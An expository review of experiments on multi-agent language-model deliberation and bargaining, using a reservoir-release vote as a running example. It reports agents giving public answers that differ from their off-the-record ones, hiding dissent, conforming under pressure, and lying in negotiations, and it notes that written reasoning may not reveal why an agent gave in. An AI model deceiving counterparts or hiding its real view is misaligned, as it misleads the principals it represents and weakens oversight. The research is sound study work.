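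The experiment has some limitations. The agents in the opening debate also ran on different models in the second condition, so the evaluators read different arguments than in the first. Sela tested only one model in the single-model condition, and another might have produced more varied votes. All the models were small, and larger ones may keep to an assigned value better.

The three security evaluators had the same value but ran on different models, and they behaved quite differently. One consistently chose established methods, while another often drifted into arguments about performance. So some of the variety that came from mixing models was due to differences between the models, not to the values Sela had assigned.

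### Checking the reasoning against the assigned value

Sela therefore checked whether each evaluator's reasoning fitted its value. Claude Sonnet 4 read the reasoning and a definition of the value, without seeing the evaluator's ranking or the debate, and scored the fit from 0 to 1. Sela then recounted the rankings, giving more weight to evaluators with higher scores.

On child welfare, the recount reduced concentration from 46.1% to 40.8%. Many of the evaluators who supported the popular option had low scores, so the dissenters gained influence. On housing, the recount raised concentration slightly, from 22.9% to 26.6%. The evaluators for performance and risk-taking had the highest average scores, 0.95 and 0.86, and both usually chose deregulation. Those for pragmatism and simplicity had the lowest, 0.63 and 0.61, and usually chose something else. If only these four had voted, with the first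 two choosing deregulation and the last two public housing, weighting by score would have turned a 2–2 tie into 1.81 to 1.24 in favour of deregulation.

A system that gives more weight to good reasoning favours whichever values the better models argue for. In the reservoir case, a rich city could gain influence by paying for a more articulate agent than the trust could afford. Sela recommends reporting both the weighted and unweighted results.

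The scores seem fairly reliable. When GPT-5.2 scored a sample of the same reasoning, its scores correlated with Claude's at 0.74 on child welfare and 0.88 on housing. But both judges may have been responding to vocabulary. An evaluator that defends a proven programme on grounds of security will naturally use words like "stable" and "safe", but it is harder to sound faithful to security when defending deregulation on the same grounds.

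### Agreement that loses the facts

Agents can also reach agreement by dropping the facts that divided them. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual facts through agents' discussions of 710 personal dilemmas and 1,044 news stories. GPT-5 split each dilemma and story into short factual statements, about 12 per dilemma and 16 per news story, and marked those that could change someone's judgment. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting answer of yes or no. After each of three rounds, GPT-5 checked which facts still appeared in the agents' posts.

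In one dilemma, the writer is about to go abroad with a boyfriend whose passport has expired. The writer has reminded him several times, and now plans to say nothing more and go alone if he can't travel. One agent began with six facts and answered that the writer was wrong. After three rounds, it had changed its answer, and its post contained only two of those facts.

Groups of GPT-4.1 agents lost up to 72% of the important facts in news stories, while groups of Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5 agents lost 22–38% across the two kinds of story. A fact counted as lost when no agent in the group still mentioned it. GPT-4.1 also wrote much shorter summaries than the other two models when asked to describe a news article, so part of its loss may come from a terse style.

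Discussion made the losses worse. When GPT-4.1 agents revised their posts on news stories three times without reading anyone else's, they lost 19% of the important facts, compared with 68% when every agent read all the others' posts. The design probably added to this, because the prompt for each new round contained the agent's last post and the other agents' posts, but not the agent's original facts. The agents therefore couldn't recover a fact that nobody repeated, whereas an agent at the reservoir could read its gauge again.

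Meanwhile, the agents' answers became more alike. Wan and colleagues measured this with entropy:

H = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the share of agents giving each answer. With logarithms to base 2, four agents who split 2–2 have an entropy of 1, a 3–1 split gives 0.81, and unanimity gives 0. Entropy fell in each round as the facts disappeared. Instructions to be stubborn kept entropy higher but had little effect on how many facts survived, so a group can keep disagreeing after losing much of the information it disagreed about.

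The majority's final answer matched the answer that the underlying model gave when asked directly in 59% of cases for one arrangement of Gemini agents, and in up to 76% for one arrangement of GPT-4.1 agents. Chance alone would produce a match about half the time, so the tendency to match the model's own answer looks fairly strong for GPT-4.1 and weak for some of the Gemini groups. Wan and colleagues see this as a sign that the agents fell back on the model's existing leanings. But the model had the full story when it answered directly, so some of the matches may have occurred because the story's details supported one answer.

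A group made up of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60% of the important facts in news stories, while a group of three GPT versions kept 36%. Most of the mixed group's advantage may have come from including two models that keep more facts anyway, rather than from the mixing itself. When each of its three models worked only with copies of itself, they kept 32%, 65% and 72%, an average of 56%, which is only slightly below the mixed group's 60%.

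These losses make an agreement less likely to survive new information, because someone may later reintroduce a fact that the agents had lost. If the trust's agent stops mentioning in March that the eggs hatch late in cold years, the others may vote for an April release without considering this. A biologist's reminder could then end an agreement that nobody would have made knowing all the facts.

### Groups that go beyond their members' views

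Copies of one model can talk each other into a different answer, so the answer a model gives alone doesn't fully explain the one it gives in a group. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave six models classic dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. Each model rated how acceptable the act was from 1 to 7, first alone and then after six rounds of discussion with one or two copies of itself. All six rated such direct harm as more acceptable after discussion, although for GPT-4.1 the change was clear only in groups of three. Discussion did not significantly change the ratings for indirect harm, such as flipping a switch that will kill one person to save several.

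Human groups shift in the same direction. In 2025, the psychologist Marta Rokosz and colleagues found that people in groups do so because they pay more attention to consequences, not because they care less about moral rules. Keshmirian and colleagues looked for the models' reasons with a questionnaire that varies the consequences and the rules separately. The pooled result for all six models resembled the human one but only just reached statistical significance. The individual models differed. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents became more willing to break a rule when the benefits were large, while groups of Llama 3.3 agents became more favourable to some acts with bad overall outcomes.

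The researchers also suggest that some models became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, but the evidence is inconsistent. They report an overall increase in impartiality, while their estimates for most individual models show a decrease.

A human committee and a committee of language models could therefore both become more willing to sacrifice one person to save five, but for different reasons. In a new case about breaking a promise for a large benefit, the human committee might still object where the GPT-4.1 committee would not.

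*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports a more general version of this effect. In some model families, a group's final opinion falls outside the range of its members' starting opinions. For example, three agents that began by putting the chance that a release is safe at 40%, 50% and 60% might settle on 70%. No weighted average of their starting opinions could reach 70%, so something else must have influenced the result. A principal who tested its agent only in isolation would not anticipate this.

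### How common shallow agreement is

These experiments don't establish a single rate of shallow agreement, partly because the procedure so strongly affects whether agents agree at all. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), three agents debated everyday dilemmas. All three agreed in only 6% of debates when they had to choose from a fixed list of actions, and in 9% when they could propose their own. The researchers then combined the changes each agent wanted into one proposal and asked the agents to accept or reject it, and full agreement rose to 95%. The test covered only five scenarios and two models, but the agents' values probably didn't change as much as their rate of agreement.

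The rate also depends on how many values the agents must share for their agreement to count as deep. Most of the agreements that Sachdeva and van Nuenen recorded were shallow if the agents must cite exactly the same values, but few were if one common value is enough.

Sela's experiment provides the most direct count of how often evaluators choose the same option when their assigned values, such as security and risk-taking, should usually lead them to different ones. Sela also checked whether both evaluators were reasoning from the values they had been given.

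| Evaluators whose values should conflict | Child welfare | Housing |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed, both reasoning from their own value | 21.0% | 10.5% |
| Agreed, at least one not doing so | 21.0% | 7.6% |
| Disagreed, both reasoning from their own value | 34.3% | 34.3% |
| Disagreed, at least one not doing so | 23.8% | 47.6% |

The first row shows shallow agreement in the strict sense, where two evaluators reasoned from different values and still chose the same option. This happened in about a fifth of the pairs on child welfare and a tenth on housing. As many pairs, or nearly as many, agreed only after at least one evaluator had stopped reasoning from its own value, so their agreement was not fully between different values.

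Much of the disagreement was doubtful too, since on housing more than half of the disagreeing pairs included an evaluator whose reasoning didn't fit its value. These numbers are rough because they come from small models and because half of the pairs involved creativity, a value that had no evaluator of its own.

The principals at the reservoir could run a similar check before relying on a unanimous vote. They could give each agent's instructions to a different model and repeat the vote several times. If an agent's vote changed with the model, its instructions alone would not explain the vote. If all the votes stayed the same, the principals could change the instructions, for example by telling the trust's agent to care only about wheat. If that agent still voted the same way and gave the same reasons, it would not be representing the trust.

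## Saying yes without being persuaded

Suppose the trust's agent passes that check. When questioned alone, it wants to hold the water back to protect the fish. It then reads messages from the other two agents, both in favour of a release, and votes for a release. The vote is unanimous, but it doesn't show whether the others persuaded the trust's agent or it only went along.

### Compliance, acceptance and pluralistic ignorance

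Since the 1950s, social psychologists have distinguished public compliance, where someone gives the group's answer but would answer differently in private, from private acceptance, where they would give the group's answer in private too. The best-known evidence of compliance comes from Solomon Asch, who asked people to judge the lengths of lines after a group of actors all gave the same wrong answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that his participants went along with the actors on about 32% of such trials.

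*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) describes two kinds of influence that can lead to conformity. Normative influence comes from wanting the group's approval and is stronger when others are watching. Informational influence comes from treating other people's answers as evidence and can lead someone to privately accept those answers.

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for expressing a preference in public that differs from one's private preference. He defines a private preference as what someone "would express in the absence of social pressures", in a passage from his book quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*. This definition is convenient for studying AI models because researchers can compare what a model says in public and in private without deciding whether it really prefers anything.

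Preference falsification can lead to pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a norm but go along with it because each thinks the others support it. In 1993, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported that college students overestimated how comfortable other students were with drinking on campus, a mistake that helped keep the drinking going.

Each of these could be behind a unanimous vote for a release:

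| | What the agents would say in private |
|---|---|
| Honest agreement for different reasons | Each wants a release, for its own reason |
| Private acceptance | The trust's agent now wants a release, because the others convinced it |
| Public compliance, or preference falsification | The trust's agent still wants to hold the water |
| Pluralistic ignorance | Most of the agents want to hold the water, and each thinks it is alone |

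Unlike agents in a case of spurious unanimity, a compliant agent doesn't want the action it votes for, so the agreement depends on the pressure that made it comply. If the trust's agent gave in because the city pays for the dam's upkeep, it may change its vote as soon as the city stops paying. Pluralistic ignorance can end even more easily, since the agents only have to find out what the others think.

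### Answers that change without any pressure

We need to know whether other agents influenced an agent's change of answer before we can ask whether they persuaded it. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of GPT-4o difficult multiple-choice questions. When the copies disagreed, each answered again under three separate conditions: after reconsidering alone, after seeing the other copies' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

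The copies changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered them without seeing any others. Of the answers they kept, they changed 29% to another copy's answer when they could see what the others had said. Of these 960 changes, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Only comparing answers before and after a discussion would therefore overestimate its influence, and treating all conformity as a fault would miss the corrections.

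The 37% is specific to one model and one set of instructions. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers without seeing any other answers, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. In a separate test, telling a model to reconsider led to about twice as many changes as telling it to answer again. The trust could control for this by running its agent a second time with the other agents' messages removed.

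### Looking for a step that nobody stated

When other agents do cause the change, the new answer still doesn't show what happened to the old view. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for traces of it inside four models. They first tried to detect the answer that a model would have preferred on a multiple-choice question. As a check, they ordered the model to report a particular letter regardless of its own answer. Their method ranked the model's own letter first in none of 1,000 cases, so it was useless for this purpose. They decided to look for a premise behind the answer instead, and fixed their hypotheses in advance. The experiment had four steps:

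1. The model completes a factual statement that takes two steps to work out, such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located". It has to get from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. Nobody mentions Spain, which Ni and Zou call the bridge.
2. If the model answers correctly, three scripted peers then unanimously give the same wrong answer, such as Rome.
3. A moderator asks the model to answer again, with its first answer still in view.
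4. As the model begins its second answer, the researchers record its activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to its output. A mathematical tool called the Jacobian lens translates these into a ranking of the words that the model is poised to produce.

Ni and Zou measured how often the bridge appeared among the top 100 entries in a vocabulary of at least 128,000, then subtracted how often a control, an unrelated name from another question, appeared there. The result would be 1 if the bridge always appeared and the control never did, and 0 if they appeared equally often.

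| Model | Gave in | Reading when it gave in | Gave in, first answer hidden | Reading when it gave in, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

The smaller Qwen model rarely gave in, and never on questions about capitals. When it did, the original bridge was usually still near the top of the ranking as the model stated the wrong answer. This trace of the original bridge was weaker in the larger Qwen model and in Gemma, and almost absent in Llama.

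The model may have worked back to the bridge from its own earlier answer, much as it could get from "Madrid" to Spain. To rule this out, Ni and Zou replaced the first answer with the words "answer submitted" and reran the test. The bridge was still present in all four models, including Llama, so a model can work it out from the question alone while stating the majority's answer. Hiding the first answer also raised the rate at which the smaller Qwen model gave in from 8% to 89%, and lowered Llama's from 90% to 71%. Requiring agents to see their own earlier votes might therefore make some models more independent and others less so.

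The trace can also affect the answer, at least in the Qwen models. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the original bridge, the smaller Qwen model's most likely answer returned to the original in 41% of cases, compared with 8% for an unrelated bridge. The larger Qwen model's figures were 19% and 9%, and the change had little effect on the other two models.

Ni and Zou use "silent dissent" to mean that the model still represents a premise of the answer it gave up, and they don't call this trace a belief. The size of the trace depends on the cut-off. If the bridge has to be in the top 10 rather than the top 100, the reading falls to 0.12 for the smaller Qwen model and to zero for the others. A low reading doesn't show that the peers persuaded the model. When a coordinator ordered the models to state a wrong answer, three of them had readings of 0.04 or less, although nobody had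 argued for that answer.

The premises were also all facts, such as which country a church is in. The closest equivalent at the reservoir would be whether there are still eggs in the gravel. We can't tell from the experiment whether a judgement that eggs matter more than wheat leaves a similar trace in an agent that votes against it.

### The pull of an agent's own view

The course of a discussion can also suggest that agents keep a view of their own. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* explains why some groups go beyond their members' starting opinions by supposing that each agent has a fixed opinion, its anchor. In every round, the agent moves part of the way towards its neighbour's opinion and part of the way towards its anchor:

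new opinion = old opinion + α(neighbour's opinion − old opinion) + β(anchor − old opinion)

Suppose an agent puts the chance that a release is safe at 60%, its neighbour says 40%, and its anchor is 80%. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.3, the neighbour's estimate lowers the agent's by 4 points and the anchor raises it by 6. The agent ends the round at 62%, more confident than when it started, even though its neighbour was less confident.

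The researchers infer each agent's anchor from the opinions it states, and the anchor may differ from the agent's starting opinion. For Llama-3.1-70B, the anchors were usually well outside the range of starting opinions, and the formula predicted new discussions much better than simpler formulas did. For Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b, the anchors were mostly close to the starting opinions, as we would expect if those opinions kept influencing the agents throughout the discussion. But this is weak evidence, because a formula with no anchors predicted these two models' new discussions at least as well.

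The researchers also tried to distinguish compliance from acceptance, but five rounds of discussion gave them too little data. A change in an agent's stated opinion would suggest acceptance if its anchor moved too, and compliance if the anchor stayed put.

### A norm that most agents had instructions to oppose

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) tested whether groups of language models can show pluralistic ignorance. It used 100 scenarios, each about a policy, such as a company's order to return to the office or a neighbourhood's plan to phase out petrol leaf blowers. In each scenario, 20 copies of one model discussed the policy. Their instructions gave 16 of them a private belief against it and 4 a belief in favour.

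YS first asked the agents in private what they really thought. The agents then held two rounds of discussion, with eight randomly chosen speakers in each. Next, YS inserted a message from a dissenter who admitted to serious concerns and asked whether anyone else felt the same way. Two more rounds followed.

Across eight models, 64% to 94% of the agents instructed to oppose the policy conformed in public. The dissenter seldom changed this. YS counted a cascade when public opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points after the dissenter's message. Cascades occurred in 48% of scenarios for GPT-4o, but in at most 26% for each of the other seven models and in none for Kimi-K2.7.

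Human groups can respond much more readily. In 2020, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues reported that most of the young Saudi husbands they surveyed privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. When the husbands learned the true figure, more of them signed their wives up for a job-matching service. YS tried something similar by having a dissenter announce that 80% of the group had opposed the policy in an anonymous poll. Compared with the original message, this led to more cascades for Llama 3.3, fewer for GPT-4o, and still none for Kimi.

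The design makes the conformity rates hard to interpret. The agents' instructions told them to share their thoughts "while fitting in" and said that most people seemed to support the policy, so some agents may have conformed only because they were instructed to. Neutral remarks also counted as conforming, so an agent that said "I'd like to know what this will cost" would have been counted even though it hadn't endorsed anything.

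YS scored the remarks by searching for keywords, counting words like "concerns" and "harmful" as opposition and phrases like "makes sense" and "good idea" as support. This method could misread "I'm not sure this is a good idea" as support. In a check on GPT-4o-mini, human readers agreed with the software 82% of the time and found more conformity than it did. YS didn't report a similar check for the other seven models.

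To test how much the instructions mattered, YS removed the goal of fitting in and the description of the group's support. Conformity fell from 92% to 52% for Llama 3.3, barely changed for Kimi, and rose from 79% to 89% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with an overall range of 52% to 92%. YS concludes that conformity comes from the interaction between the agents and not from the instructions. That seems too strong, because we don't know how many neutral remarks the agents would have made under no pressure, and even the shortest instructions called the agent's view a "private belief", which may suggest that the agent should keep it to itself.

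The result still matters to the trust, whose agent also gets its priorities from instructions. If the agent makes a neutral remark when it should object to a release, it has failed the trust, whether or not it was conforming.

### What agents say off the record

In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model took roles in a professional decision, such as whether to submit a manuscript to a journal. They were not told to agree or fit in. At every turn, each copy gave one answer that the other would see and one off the record.

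With no added pressure, the two answers took different sides about 3% of the time. The researchers then gave one agent a reason to avoid open disagreement, such as a past obligation to the other agent or a future need for its support. That agent's two answers then differed about 40% of the time. The rate was over 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 60–67% for GPT-5.4 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.6. In some off-the-record answers, agents gave career risk as their reason for agreeing in public.

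These were matters of judgement with no correct answer, so they resemble a vote on the reservoir more closely than a question about capital cities does. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues treat the off-the-record answers only as evidence that a model can say different things to different audiences, not as the models' true beliefs. Still, the result suggests that the city's agent might win the trust's vote just by mentioning who pays for the dam.

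### Agents that change their answer but don't say so

Agents can also be persuaded without saying so. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, had groups of ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds. In some groups, three of the ten had instructions to keep asserting the same false answer. The other seven endorsed it publicly in 19.7% of their turns but gave it privately in 51.6%. Agents that gave the false answer privately usually ignored the claim or hedged about it in the discussion.

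The researchers asked the agents again for their own view, in case they had only been reporting what the group had said. The agents kept 86% of their false answers. This is closer to private acceptance than to compliance, and it fits a pattern in human groups, where a persistent minority tends to change people's private judgements more than their public behaviour. Someone who read only the discussion would have missed most of the change in the agents' views.

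Agents that comply in public may also come to accept the answer in private. Huang and colleagues looked at agents that held the true answer and spoke first in a round. By the end of the round, 28% of those that publicly endorsed the false answer also gave it in private, compared with 2% of those that publicly rejected it. The agents that endorsed it may already have been wavering, so this doesn't prove that endorsing it changed their minds.

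Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, worked out how these two habits together affect a group in which only a few members have the right answer. Let *c* be the probability that an agent that disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway, and *a* the probability that it then adopts that answer in private. Let γ (gamma) be the net rate at which open dissent leads agents to the right answer. The minority grows only if

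(1 − *c*)γ > *ca*, or equivalently *c* < γ/(γ + *a*)

If γ is 0.3 and *a* is 0.2, the group can recover as long as agents hide their disagreement less than 60% of the time. If *a* rises to 0.6, the limit falls to 33%. In experiments with nine models, groups gained less from discussion the further they were above their limit. Agents hid their disagreement less often when told to answer honestly and more often when told to value cohesion. So principals who tell their agents to be cooperative may get agreement but hear about fewer mistakes. The mathematical model applies only to questions with a right answer, so at the reservoir it applies to the forecast but not to the value of fish.

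### Asking agents for their reasons

Requiring every agent to disclose its reasons along with its vote might not reveal which agents were persuaded. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in their November review, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, that a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what drives its answers. An agent that has only gone along with the others can still write a good argument for their answer, so the record might show three sound reasons for a release and no sign that one agent had given in.

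Stated reasons are still useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how well some models could predict what others would do, with and without seeing the others' explanations. Explanations from the models that gave the most informative ones corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This suggests treating a stated reason as a prediction and testing it. If the trust's agent says it supports a release because the eggs have hatched, the principals can give a copy of the agent the same messages and a report that the eggs haven't hatched. The copy should then oppose the release.

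Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran a test of this kind on small models. A model might reject a film, for example, because the description didn't say when the director died. Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death and asked again. In one of three versions of the experiment, this made the model switch to the rejected option clearly more often than an irrelevant sentence did. In the other two, the difference wasn't statistically significant. In one version, even an irrelevant sentence had more effect when added to the rejected option than to one the model hadn't mentioned. The principals would therefore also need a control, such as another copy of the agent that gets an irrelevant report about the fish.

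Who sees the reasons also matters. Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o a wrong answer from a peer on questions where it had seemed easy to mislead. It adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time when the answer came alone, and 87% of the time when it came with a plausible but false explanation. The explanations also made two other models more likely to adopt the wrong answer. Making agents explain themselves to each other could therefore increase conformity, and some of the agents that conformed would actually be persuaded.

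The agents could instead send their votes and reasons to the river authority both before and after they read each other's messages. The authority would then know which agents had changed their votes, though some would have changed them without reading the messages, and others would have changed them for good reasons. It should also ask each agent for the evidence against its own vote. Mansuri and colleagues found that models which reason before answering tended to share the clues that supported their own answer and withhold the rest. An agent that had decided to support a release might not mention that there were still eggs in the gravel unless someone asked.

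## How language model agents bargain

An agent that disagrees with the others can hold out, give in, or trade. For example, the trust's agent might accept more irrigation in July if the others hold the water back in March. Such a deal is a shallow agreement almost by design, because each agent only has to check that the whole package is good enough for its principal. In some experiments language models strike such deals as well as trained people do, and in others they almost never reach one. Researchers have paid much less attention to what happens after a deal is made.

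### A game with secret scores

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, turned a classroom negotiation exercise into a test for language models. Six parties negotiate over five issues in a building project. Each issue has three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals. Every party has a secret score for each option and a minimum total it will accept.

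A smaller version for the reservoir could have three issues with two options each:

| Issue | Option | City | Cooperative | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Hold the water | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| | Release it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| July irrigation | Full | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| | Half | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Dam repairs | City pays | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| | All three pay | 40 | 0 | 0 |

If each party needs at least 50 points, only two of the eight possible deals are acceptable to everyone. In both, the agents hold the water in March. One deal combines full irrigation with shared repair costs and gives the city 70 points, the cooperative 80 and the trust 60. The other combines half irrigation with repairs paid for by the city and gives the city 60, the cooperative 60 and the trust 100. The scores measure how much each party wants something but don't include its reasons for wanting it.

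In the original game, a deal counts as a success if it satisfies five of the six parties, including two with a veto. The agents take turns speaking, working out their scores on a private scratchpad, and the party behind the project then makes a final offer. With the best set of instructions, GPT-4 agents succeeded in 81% of games but satisfied all six parties in only 33%. Without the instruction to work out what the others wanted, their success rate fell to 60%. GPT-3.5 agents never succeeded in more than 20% of games.

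### Whether the agents needed to talk

García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, repeated the experiment with other models and added a version with no conversation, in which the lead agent read the rules, thought about them alone and proposed a deal in one step. With GPT-4o mini, the final deal succeeded in eight of ten games when six agents talked and in nine of ten when the lead agent worked alone, a difference of only one game.

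The lead agent could guess most of what it needed from the rules, since a party called the Environmental League will oppose damage to wildlife. The other agents also had little power, because the software voted for them and accepted any offer that met their minimum. Once the lead agent had found an acceptable deal, there was usually no way to improve it for one party without making it worse for another. Switching between the two acceptable deals at the reservoir would also make someone worse off, because the trust prefers one and the remaining two parties prefer the other.

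So success in this game is poor evidence that models can negotiate. It does suggest that agents can find acceptable terms without discussing their reasons, at least when their aims are obvious. An agent with unusual priorities would be easy to misread. Talking may also have helped to win over the last party. With Qwen 2.5 32B, 30% of games with conversation ended in a deal that satisfied all six parties, while the lead agent working alone satisfied five but never six. This matters at the reservoir, where all three have to accept.

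### Knowing what the other side wants

A good negotiator gives up things it cares little about in return for things it cares about more. This is easier if it knows the other side's priorities. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use such knowledge. Two agents, acting as the buyer and seller of a car, negotiated ten terms, including price, colour and warranty. In some conditions, one or both received a ranked summary of what the other wanted. The researchers scored each agent's result from 0 (where it would walk away) to 1 (its ideal deal).

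| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.45 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.67 | 0.44 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.72 | 0.40 | 22% |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.42 | 14% |

Sellers did slightly worse when they knew what the buyer wanted. Their written reasoning, recorded at every turn, shows that they understood the information. They used it to please the buyer but often got nothing in return. Requiring agents to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer didn't help, and more negotiations failed.

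The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. A deal that depends on who spoke first may be fragile, because a party that reconsiders it may see no good reason for its terms. Still, when both sides knew each other's priorities, the average deal was close to the point where neither could gain without the other losing.

Most of these results come from one model, Qwen3-235B, although the researchers repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) covers 13 models and finds a similar gap between closing a deal and getting a good one. Among the models that reached a deal at least 97% of the time when one was possible, scores for the value they gained ranged from 0.52 to 0.69. Every model gained less when the other side's language contained useful clues. Friendly language led agents to concede too much. *When LLM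 Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that, in simulated supply contract negotiations, more capable models captured more of the available gains and were better at avoiding contracts that left them worse off than no deal.

The strongest models in Zhu, Cui and colleagues' (2026) *PieArena* did better still. *PieArena* compared models with a business school's MBA students on cases from the school's negotiation course. In a job negotiation with several issues, two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.96 on a measure of joint gains, compared with 0.87 for pairs of students. When GPT-5 bargained against students over the price of a property, it took 60% of the gains. In another job negotiation, the students took 54%, not significantly different from an even split.

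Many of the models lied. Among those the researchers highlight, the rate ranged from about 11% for Grok 4 to 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a larger share, but a deal that depends on a lie may fail if the other side learns the truth. Lying was often more common when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate, for example, was 50% in price-only negotiations and 23% in those with several issues. The agents at the reservoir might therefore do better to negotiate the March release together with irrigation and repairs, which would give them more to trade and perhaps less reason to bluff.

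They could also tell a neutral party their priorities instead of revealing them to each other. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) gives this role to a language model, which asks each side about its interests in a short conversation and then uses what it learns. At the reservoir, the river authority could run such a model if all three principals trusted it with their secrets.

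### Failing to agree with nothing at stake

Agents can fail to agree even when they have no conflicting interests. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a random number and had no reason to prefer one number to another. The agents had up to 50 rounds to exchange proposals and explanations. A run succeeded if they all ended with the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

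Only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded, and most of the failures were groups that ran out of time. Groups of 4 succeeded 47% of the time and groups of 16 only 33%. The researchers tested two small models. The larger one succeeded 67% of the time and the smaller one 16%, so current leading models would probably find the task easier. When the instructions no longer mentioned that some agents might be malicious, the larger model's success rate rose from 59% to 75%, although there were no malicious agents in either case.

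Strongly held values can't explain these failures, so a deadlock at the reservoir wouldn't prove that the agents' values were incompatible. The agents might need a better procedure. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) restored agreement in similar groups with an older computer science method that makes agents ignore the most extreme proposals. In theory, agreement is possible as long as fewer than a third of the agents are malicious or faulty.

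That method suits agents that are trying to agree on a number and don't mind which, but it could be harmful among agents with different values. If the city and the cooperative propose releasing 5 and 6 units of water and the trust proposes none, the method would ignore the trust's proposal as extreme, and the agents would reach agreement by disregarding the fish.

### Notes that made agreement possible

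In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) studied a harder negotiation, in which parties with conflicting aims had to settle several issues within 15 turns. In one scenario, manufacturers, data centres, utilities and essential services negotiated over whose electricity to cut in an emergency. On each turn, an agent could support, oppose, concede, make a counterproposal or leave. If the parties didn't agree, a public authority would decide.

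The parties failed to agree in 314 of 315 runs. Turning on the models' reasoning modes made no difference to this. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 made a counterproposal on every turn of every run. DeepSeek V3.2 looked much more flexible in the electricity scenario, where its agents softened their positions in 93% of runs, but they never reached agreement either.

Andric then had each agent keep short private notes on its own concessions, the others' concessions, the current state of the talks, its opponents and the open issues. With these notes, 141 of 180 runs ended in agreement. Other kinds of notes didn't help, and neither did letting the agents think freely in private or giving them a ready-made summary of who had softened their position. Andric suggests that the notes helped the agents see how close they were to a deal, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

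The agents may have had a good reason to hold out, since the authority would settle everything without penalty to them. Andric answers that simple scripted agents, programmed to concede as the deadline approached, agreed in 14 of 15 runs under the same rules. This shows that agreement was possible, but not that conceding was in each party's interest. The game had no scores, so nobody can say which parties would have been better off with the authority's decision. The software also counted a run as a compromise if at least two parties kept conceding near the end, without checking that everyone had accepted the same terms.

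These rules may partly explain the contrast with PieArena, where models closed 79% to 97% of their deals. PieArena's negotiations had two parties, and each fell back on its own outside option if they failed to agree. A river authority that promises to settle every dispute could remove the pressure to compromise. The effect of the notes is another sign that the rate of agreement depends heavily on the procedure as well as on the agents' values.

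### Rewarding agreement

Developers can also train models to agree. For *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,100 dilemmas with the help of another model, along with 25 pairs of opposed personas, such as one that wants the cheapest solution and one that wants the best quality. In each dialogue, two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model took opposite personas and had up to seven turns to agree on a plan.

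A second model, GPT-4o mini, judged whether both agents had accepted the same concrete plan. If they had, it scored the plan from 0 to 5 for "Collective Agency", the researchers' term for expanding everyone's knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. The reward was zero if they hadn't agreed.

The researchers tested the trained model on 100 conflicts it hadn't seen. They compared it with the original model and with one trained for Collective Agency without negotiation. GPT-5.2 judged which answer was better.

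| Comparison | First model won on resolving the conflict | First model won on Collective Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to negotiate, against original | 63% | 62% |
| Trained to negotiate, against trained alone | 73% | 51% |
| Trained alone, against original | 42% | 58% |

Training for good values without negotiation apparently made the model worse at resolving conflicts. The model trained to negotiate also agreed faster, after 1.6 rounds on average instead of 2.1. But the original model already reached agreement about 91% of the time, and training raised this only to about 97%. (These win rates are for answers with some randomness. Without it, the advantage over the original model in resolving conflicts was 57% and varied a lot between runs.)

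The reward gives agents a strong reason not to end a dialogue in disagreement. The training method compares eight dialogues about the same dilemma and converts each reward *r* into

(*r* − average reward) / standard deviation

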